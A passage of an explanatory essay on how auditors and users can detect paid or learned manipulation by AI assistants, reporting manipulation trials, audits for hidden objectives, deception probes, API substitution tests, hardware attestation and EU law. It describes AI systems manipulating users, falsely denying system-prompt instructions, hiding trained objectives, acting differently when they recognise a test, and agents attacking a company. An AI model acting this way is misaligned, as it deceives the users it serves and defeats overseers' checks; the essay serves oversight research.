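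In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind ran nine such trials of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people (3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India). Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements, and gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. A third of them then turned over cards with short arguments, while the rest talked to Gemini for at least five exchanges. Everyone then gave their view again. They could also act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

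Gemini had a secret goal in all of these conversations. In one version, its instructions also told it to use manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish efficacy, or whether people change their beliefs or behaviour, from propensity, or how often the model uses manipulative tactics. Efficacy bears on the effect claim and propensity on the method claim. To measure propensity, they had another language model check the replies about policies for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the tested model's instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they gave only a goal.

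So a site could get some manipulation just by telling its assistant to encourage people to accept partner jobs, without saying how. If the manipulative 8.8% of replies were spread randomly across conversations, 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one. Manipulative replies probably cluster in certain conversations, so the true share is likely lower.

The extra tactics made surprisingly little difference to what people believed:

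| Subject | Conversations compared with cards | Effect of also telling the model to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions changed more people's beliefs and got more petition signatures | No reliable difference |
| Investment funds | Both versions changed more people's beliefs and led more people to stake their bonus | Strengthened more people's existing views, with no other reliable difference |
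| Food supplements | The manipulative version made more people switch sides; the goal-only version strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did | Made more people switch sides |

Some tactics may have backfired. People were less likely to move in the model's direction when it appealed to fear or guilt, but changed more when it disparaged others or sowed doubt about the person's surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have used guilt with people who were already resisting. Either way, the number of tactics is a poor measure of influence, as were most detectors' scores in *The Hidden Puppet Master*.

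The design limits how far the trials' results apply to an ordinary assistant. The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison measures how much more a conversation moves people than slanted reading does, and it probably understates the conversation's total effect. This may partly explain the weak results on supplements, where the cards were made to look like focus-group reviews and were unusually persuasive.

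The other limit is that Gemini had a secret goal in every conversation, so the trials didn't measure how often it manipulates people of its own accord. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google's summary of the research, describes the two versions as cases where the researchers told the model to be manipulative and cases where they "didn't", so a reader could easily mistake the 8.8% for the rate of unprompted manipulation.

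Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that efficacy also includes fair persuasion, because some people may have changed their minds for good reasons. An auditor of the recruitment site could address this by using random labels, as in the bookshop experiment. The auditor would pick offers at random, tell the assistant that those employers are partners, and see whether users accept those offers more often. Good advice couldn't explain the difference, because the partners were chosen at random.

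Such a trial would have to use the site's own users or people like them. In Akbulut and colleagues' data, 22 of 24 comparisons between India and one of the two Western countries showed a reliable difference, and results for one topic didn't predict results for another. The study didn't include career advice.

Access also lets researchers turn a trait up and down, as Gausen describes. Her colleagues studied 3,500 people over a month, using versions of a model that sought a relationship with the user to different degrees. They made these versions with steering vectors, which are patterns added to a model's activations, much as Lindsey injected the concept of dust. People wanted more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less, and they grew most attached to versions that sought a relationship moderately. A trial of only the most and least relationship-seeking versions would have missed that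 peak. An auditor could vary an assistant's enthusiasm for job moves in the same way.

### Would the model follow the order?

Trials with people are slow and expensive, and researchers can't ethically run them on the most harmful topics. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) avoided these problems by testing whether models would try to persuade someone. Each model was instructed to persuade a simulated user of one of 600 claims, from "cake is better than pie" to "you should abduct people", and another model judged from its messages whether it had tried.

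Many models attempted persuasion even on harmful topics. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious, did so in around 30% of cases on the most ethically fraught topics. GPT-4o refused to persuade on 10% to 40% of the clearly harmful topics, but on almost none after the researchers trained away its safeguards. These models are now old. After Kowal and colleagues reported the problem, Google reduced how often a later Gemini model attempted persuasion on extreme topics by more than 50 percentage points.

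Newer models behaved better on terrorism, but that does little to protect the user with the job offer, because every model in the test complied with requests on harmless topics. Persuading someone to take a decent job is much closer to praising cake than to recruiting for a terrorist group. A model can therefore refuse every dangerous request in such a test and still follow the recruitment site's instruction.

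The assistant might also follow an instruction to deny that it has the partner instruction. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and that it more often follows system prompts that ask it to assert something it knows to be false, if it judges the harm to be low. It might well judge "I have no instructions about particular employers" to be a low-harm falsehood. An auditor can test this by adding the partner instruction and an order to conceal it, asking the assistant about both many times, and counting the false denials. That would replace the invented 99% in the earlier calculation with a measured figure for one model under one prompt.

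### Searching for a hidden aim

Auditors can easily read a system prompt, but an aim acquired in training is stored in billions of weights. To find out whether auditors could uncover such an aim, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a contest in 2025. They first gave a model the secret objective of doing whatever reward models supposedly rate highly, even when that made the answer worse for the user. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 such preferences, including one for chocolate in recipes, and then rewarded it for catering to some of them. They also trained it not to reveal the objective.

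Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three with access to its weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, and failed. Access clearly helped, though it is hard to judge how much from a single failed team. The training data also contained documents that described the preferences outright, which gave the successful teams something to search for. A company that accidentally taught its assistant a bias would have no such documents.

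*AuditBench* (2026) turned this kind of contest into a benchmark, using the 56 models with planted behaviours on which Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter. An AI agent investigates the models, so researchers can compare how often it succeeds with different tools. Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box tools also examine its internal workings.

The black-box tools did best overall, provided the researchers built a structure around them, because the agent tended to underuse tools when left to decide for itself. White-box tools helped with some models, but their raw output was too long and noisy for the agent, and the researchers had to filter it in several stages. The black-box result is encouraging for auditors whom a developer denies access to a model's internals, because they may learn a good deal by asking many well-chosen questions.

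How a model had learned its behaviour greatly affected how easily auditors could find it. Behaviours learned from documents that described them were easier to find than those learned from example conversations. An assistant that picked up a habit of encouragement from users' ratings learned it from conversations, so it probably resembles the harder cases. The researchers had also trained models to hide their behaviour, and those trained with feedback on good and bad answers were harder to audit than those trained to imitate good answers.

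With the adapter, Shenoy and colleagues' investigator identified the behaviour 59% of the time. If an audit did equally well on real assistants and never raised a false alarm, it would work as follows on 1,000 assistants, 100 of which were manipulative. It would clear all 900 clean assistants and miss 41 of the manipulative ones. An assistant that passed would have a 4.4% chance of being manipulative, down from 10%. That is far better evidence than a denial, which left the chance at 10.1%.

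Both assumptions are optimistic. *AuditBench* cites evidence that the kind of training used to plant a behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of what a model represents. An aim that emerged gradually during training might be spread more widely and be harder to detect. *AuditBench* therefore recommends validating audit tools on many different kinds of model, since nobody knows which kind future systems will resemble.

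### Reading what the model represents

A probe like those that Martorell and Bianchi used to read a model's moods could also help an auditor look for lying. To build one, researchers collect replies that they know to be honest or deceptive and record the activations behind each reply as a list of numbers. They score a reply by multiplying each number by its own weight and adding up the results, and they choose the weights so that deceptive replies score high and honest ones low. They can then score new replies without already knowing which are honest.

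Probes can work well on plain deception. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, reported a probe that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive replies in their tests when set to flag 1% of ordinary ones. But if only 1% of replies were deceptive, about half of those flagged would be honest. The team did not yet consider the probe a robust defence.

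The recruitment site's assistant can steer the user with true statements, so a probe for lying might have nothing to detect. An auditor would want a probe that responds to the aim of getting her to accept a job offer. The auditor can easily produce examples by running the assistant on hundreds of offers, half of them with the paid instruction, and then fit the probe to tell the two halves apart. But the probe might just learn to recognise that the system prompt mentions partner employers. To rule that out, the auditor should test it on models that push job moves because of their training and have no such instruction.

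Brandon Jaipersaud, David Krueger and Ekdeep Singh Lubana (2025) fitted probes to a model's activations as it processed persuasive conversations. The probes could identify when the listener was persuaded and which strategy the persuader used. These findings show how the model represented a conversation, but they don't establish whether a model is itself trying to persuade its user. Still, an assistant that tracks when a user is persuaded has information it could use to steer her.

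*AuditBench* also included two tools that researchers can use without knowing beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into thousands of simpler patterns, which researchers label by reading the texts that trigger them. An activation decoder is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and generates answers to questions about them. An auditor could give it the activations from just before the assistant recommends the move and ask which action the assistant is steering the user toward.

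The answer might be only a plausible guess based on the topic. A decoder that registers that the conversation is about a job offer on a recruitment site could output "accept" without detecting any aim. The auditor should therefore repeat the question with the instruction reversed, so that the assistant favours staying. If the decoder still outputs "accept", its answer is probably a guess.

### Thousands of simulated conversations

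Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions in which another AI model investigated it. The investigator could write the system prompt, play the user, and go back and try a different question. A judge model then scored each session on several dozen measures. Several covered behaviour close to manipulation, including deceiving users without being told to, leaving out facts they would clearly find important, obeying instructions to deceive them, and subtly favouring the model or its developer. Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than earlier models and scored about the same as other recent models on deception and important omissions.

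Anthropic warns that the scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because they depend heavily on the scenarios it chose. Scoring about the same as other recent models doesn't show that a model's advice is impartial, since they may all slant their advice. The judge was also a Claude model and may share the habits it was meant to detect. A model that includes every important fact but always puts the favourable ones first would probably score well on omissions.

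Paired questions are better at detecting a slant like that. Anthropic uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that approach political topics from opposing sides, and checks whether the model handles both with similar depth and quality. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% and Mythos 5 scored 94.9%. The user could run the same kind of test from the chat window, but not on this scale. An auditor could write similar pairs about job offers and run them with the site's system prompt in place.

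Rare behaviour remains hard to find however many sessions an auditor runs. If none of 4,100 conversations contained a particular kind of manipulation, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.07%, or some 730 cases in a million conversations. Anthropic regards this problem as an inherent limitation of testing by observation. The estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and Anthropic lists several ways in which its own do not. Most of its tests are in English, for example, and few cover very long conversations, where a model may take many turns to go wrong.

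### When the model recognises a test

Like the user's own tests, an audit is less reliable if the model recognises it. *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi's review of that model's system card, cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the model's internal patterns that represent being evaluated. Some kinds of misbehaviour then became modestly more common, in particular cooperation with harmful system prompts. The effect on other tests was limited, but an auditor of the recruitment site would be looking for exactly this kind of prompt. If the assistant suspects a test, it might ignore the paid instruction during the audit and follow it with the user.

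It is hard to measure how often this happens in newer models. During the training of Mythos 5.1, another model searched its output for signs that it was thinking about how its work would be graded, in exercises that hadn't mentioned grading. At the end of training, the second model found such signs in around 5% of the exercises meant to teach good behaviour. In long programming tasks, the rate started at over half and changed little. Thinking about a grader is related to recognising a test but isn't quite the same, and the model didn't necessarily exploit what it had noticed. The count also leaves out any awareness that the model didn't put into words.

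One remedy is to suppress the internal patterns, but this works only to the extent that researchers have found the right ones. Auditors can also make the test more realistic by replaying conversations that real users have agreed to share, with the site's actual prompt and tools. A real person's question about a job contains fewer signs of a test than an invented crisis does.

### Where to draw the line

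Auditors who have measured all this must still decide how much influence is too much, and developers have set their thresholds for very different purposes. Anthropic's thresholds apply to influence campaigns. A model reaches the lower tier if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps for a campaign that would normally take several sophisticated actors. It reaches the upper tier, Tier 2, if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight and can also win people's trust and change their beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

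To test for this, Anthropic has models run a campaign of several weeks on simulated social media that includes account bans. It uses versions with reduced safety training so that refusals don't hide what the models can do. In one scenario the model tries to depress turnout for a candidate, and in the other it tries to inflame social divisions. Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, within the range associated with Tier 2. Opus 5, which Anthropic had placed "well below" the capability needed to run an autonomous operation, scored 23.5 and 26.0.

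Anthropic nevertheless calls the result for Mythos 5.1 inconclusive. The scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes models near the threshold. Claude also simulated the targets, so nobody knows whether real people would have believed the campaign. The normally trained model refused the task. Anthropic's caution about simulated people seems right, but it means the best-documented threshold for manipulation currently depends on evidence that the test can't provide.

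Google's threshold is about conversations, and King describes it as an exploratory level for capabilities that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the company's April 2026 rules list harmful manipulation as a misuse risk, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

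Some outside testers look at more everyday conduct. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the security startup Gray Swan includes dark patterns, which are designs that trick or pressure users, among the 17 measures in its public tracker of AI risks. Dark patterns are closer to what a recruitment site might use. If the site's instruction led six more users in every hundred to accept a partner's offer, a good trial could detect the increase, but the site would probably fall far below both developers' thresholds.

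## How can a user know that an audit applies to the system they are using?

Suppose an auditor examined the recruitment site's assistant in March, found no sign that it steered people towards partner employers, and published a report. In May, the user asks the assistant about her job offer. The report helps her only if she is using the assistant that the auditor examined and can trust the auditor.

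A lot could have changed since March. The site might now send some questions to a cheaper model with different weights. It might have signed its first partner employer in April and added a line about that employer to the system prompt. The developer might have trained the model further on users' ratings without changing the model's name. Or the site might have kept the same model and prompt but added a search tool that lists partner employers first. The March report would still be accurate about the system as it was in March, but it would be useless to her. It would also be useless if the auditor had found the paid instruction and the site had a right to cut that finding.

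In the earlier example, passing an audit lowered the probability of manipulation from 10% to 4.4%. That calculation assumed the same weights, the same prompt, no further training, no other change by the site and an honest auditor. If each condition independently holds 90% of the time, all five hold only about 59% of the time. If the probability returns to 10% when any condition fails, a pass lowers it only to 6.7%. Deliberate cheating is worse, because if every manipulative site removed its paid instruction before the audit and restored it afterwards, they could all pass and the probability would stay at 10%.

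### Comparing answers with a reference copy

Many companies sell access to the same openly available models through APIs, which let other software send text to a model and receive its reply. These companies don't always run exactly the model they advertise. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit by Gao and colleagues, who found that a third of the services they tested offering Llama models deviated from the reference weights. The paper's own method relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. When asked for a random number, a model picks some numbers more often than others. Which numbers it picks most often varies between models, so the pattern in many one-word answers can serve as a fingerprint.

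*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test for services that secretly use a cheaper model for some requests. The auditor needs a copy of the advertised model. For each answer from the service, the copy calculates how surprising every word is, with less probable words counting as more surprising. The auditor then compares the total with what the model's own writing would normally produce:

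score = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

If an answer's total is 58, and the expected total is 40 with a standard deviation of 5, the answer scores 3.6. The test counts answers that score above 3.

Honest services also choose different settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. These settings tend to shift all the scores together, whereas a substitute model produces a few odd answers. The test therefore finds the temperature that brings the scores closest to zero overall, then counts the odd answers. It flags a service that produces more of them than the real model does under a range of legitimate settings.

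With 200 requests per audit, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a service used another model for one request in ten, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 comparisons. Each audit cost less than 16 US cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

The test did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one comparison with answers of ordinary length, it never detected a service that used the old release for 10% of requests, and it detected a service that did so for 25% of requests only 7% of the time. A lightly retrained recruitment assistant might be just as hard to distinguish from the version the auditor examined.

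The test is also poor at finding a paid instruction, because it treats a default system prompt as a legitimate setting. The site could add its line about partner employers and still pass. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) sets a stricter standard that counts any detectable difference, including further training or an inserted prompt, so honest differences count too. Relaxing the test to allow harmless changes to a prompt will tend to make it miss harmful ones as well. *API-TAIL* reports that an adapted version of the stricter test, recalibrated to tolerate honest settings, never caught a service that replaced one request in ten.

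The user could hardly run either test herself. If the assistant uses a model whose weights are secret, only the developer or an auditor with a copy can make the comparison. A dishonest site operator might recognise the test questions and send them to the audited model, so the auditor has to make them look like ordinary traffic. If the operator replaces only one answer in ten, a test can miss the replacements, and the user may still receive one.

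### A signature from the processor

Hardware attestation could let a user check that the audited software is handling their conversation. The site loads its software into a protected area of a processor, which even the people who run the computer can't read or change. The processor calculates a hash of the software, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters a single character. The user's device sends a new random number, and the processor signs it together with the hash, using a key that the manufacturer vouches for. Because the number is new each time, the site can't reuse an old signature. The device then checks the signature and compares the hash with the one the auditor published.

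*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the audit itself in this protected area. The processor signs the results together with hashes of the model's weights and code, and later signs the assistant's answers, so users can check that they are talking to the audited model without the developer having to reveal the weights. Speed needn't be a serious obstacle, since in 2024 Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that the protected mode on Nvidia's H100 processors slowed typical language model queries by less than 7%.

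The user still has to know what the hash covers. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes signed statements whose hash covers a public program but not the secret input the program can also take. If the recruitment site supplied its system prompt as the secret input, the signature would be valid with or without the line about partner employers. She would need a hash that included the prompt and any search tools. Then even correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt would change the hash, and the auditor would have to approve every new version.

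Attestation also shifts her trust to whatever produces and checks the evidence. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that the evidence is only as strong as the protected hardware, the list of approved software and the manufacturer's signing system. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), the software that checks the signature must be sound too. So a green tick that the recruitment site displays on its own page is no better evidence than the assistant's denial. Her browser, or an app from another provider, must check the signature.

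*The Proxy Knows Too Much* also points out that attestation identifies code but doesn't show that it is harmless. If training had taught the model to encourage job moves and the auditor had missed it, the assistant would be biased even though the signature was genuine. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) combines two signed certificates to show that running software was built from source code that passed an automated audit, without revealing either. The working version scans Python code for security flaws, which is much easier to automate than judging whether career advice is fair.

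### Published instructions and rules

A simpler remedy is for companies to publish their system prompts. Anthropic does this for its Claude apps. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, began doing it for its chatbot Grok in 2025, after hidden instructions twice changed Grok's answers. In February users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had added it without approval. In May Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on another unauthorised change to the prompt.

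Users caught the first instruction because Grok revealed it, and the second change because the replies were absurd. An instruction to show a little enthusiasm about partner employers wouldn't make the replies absurd, and an assistant could keep it secret. Publishing prompts would reveal such an instruction only if the site published its own, because the Claude prompts that Anthropic publishes don't include what other companies write when they build on its models. Even then, the user couldn't tell whether the published prompt was the one in use without attestation or an inspection.

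Developers also publish rules for their models' behaviour. Anthropic's constitution for Claude lets companies that build on the model restrict what it does, but not turn it against its users. It also lets Claude keep a system prompt confidential, but not deny having one. If the user of a site that runs on Claude discovered a false denial, she would have grounds for a complaint under these rules. But the rules don't show that the model follows them, and Anthropic found in its tests that Mythos 5.1 sometimes asserts a falsehood when a system prompt asks it to.

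### Who audits, and who decides what they publish

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, dated 15 October 2026, says that METR, a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, now has "employee-like access" at Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Customer data and the model's architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access still need its approval to publish.

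OpenAI has gone less far. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of them can read the company's internal messages and that they face limits on which employees they can talk to. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the four projects but objects that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

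Transluce's project is the most relevant to manipulation. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, studying how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation. Transluce accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

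Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. That right is valuable because readers who know what an auditor couldn't examine can tell whether the auditor tested for a problem and found none, or didn't test for it.

An auditor that takes no fee can still depend on a company for access to do its next audit. METR (2026) disclosed in June that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post on the model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR and Redwood Research later investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the two nonprofits stood by their findings, but acknowledged that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after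 serious incidents had shaped their drafting and editing. Outside funding helps a little. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it hardly needs one developer's fee, but it can't use that money to buy access to a developer's models.

These evaluators also examine developers, while the user is dealing with a recruitment site. Even if METR correctly found nothing wrong with Claude's training, a site that uses Claude could add an instruction it was paid to include the next day, so somebody would have to audit the site as well.

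### What EU law lets her prove

In the European Union, the law requires some disclosure. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* explains that Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which became applicable on 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system. The requirement doesn't apply where this is obvious. A screenshot might be enough to show that the site broke this rule, but the user already knows that she is talking to a machine. She wants to know whether a recruiter is paying for the advice, which the rule doesn't cover. EU rules on political advertising do require advertisers to name their sponsors. Those rules don't currently govern persuasive chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr see them as a model.

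Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

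The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 exclude ordinary persuasion from the ban if it is open and respects people's autonomy. They count financial harm as well as physical and psychological harm. They also allow for a system to be banned even if nobody meant it to manipulate, for example because it learned to do so from human feedback. This matters for the recruitment site, which might otherwise defend itself by saying, truthfully, that it never told the system to manipulate anyone.

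The user could prove very little of this alone. Her transcript might show that the assistant left out the one-week notice period, but she would have trouble showing that the omission was a manipulative technique rather than a poor summary. She also couldn't show that she would otherwise have declined the job, because even a randomised trial measures effects only on groups. It is also uncertain whether the harm would qualify. A dull job with a higher salary probably wouldn't, but moving her household and then losing the job at a week's notice might.

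It is unclear whether any authority has enforced either article against a chatbot. Article 50 is only a few months old, several member states were late in naming the authorities responsible, and investigations can stay confidential for a long time. But the Act lets anyone complain to a national market surveillance authority, which can demand documents that a user will never see. Saving the conversation with its date would help, because the authority would need to request the system prompt that the site was using that day.
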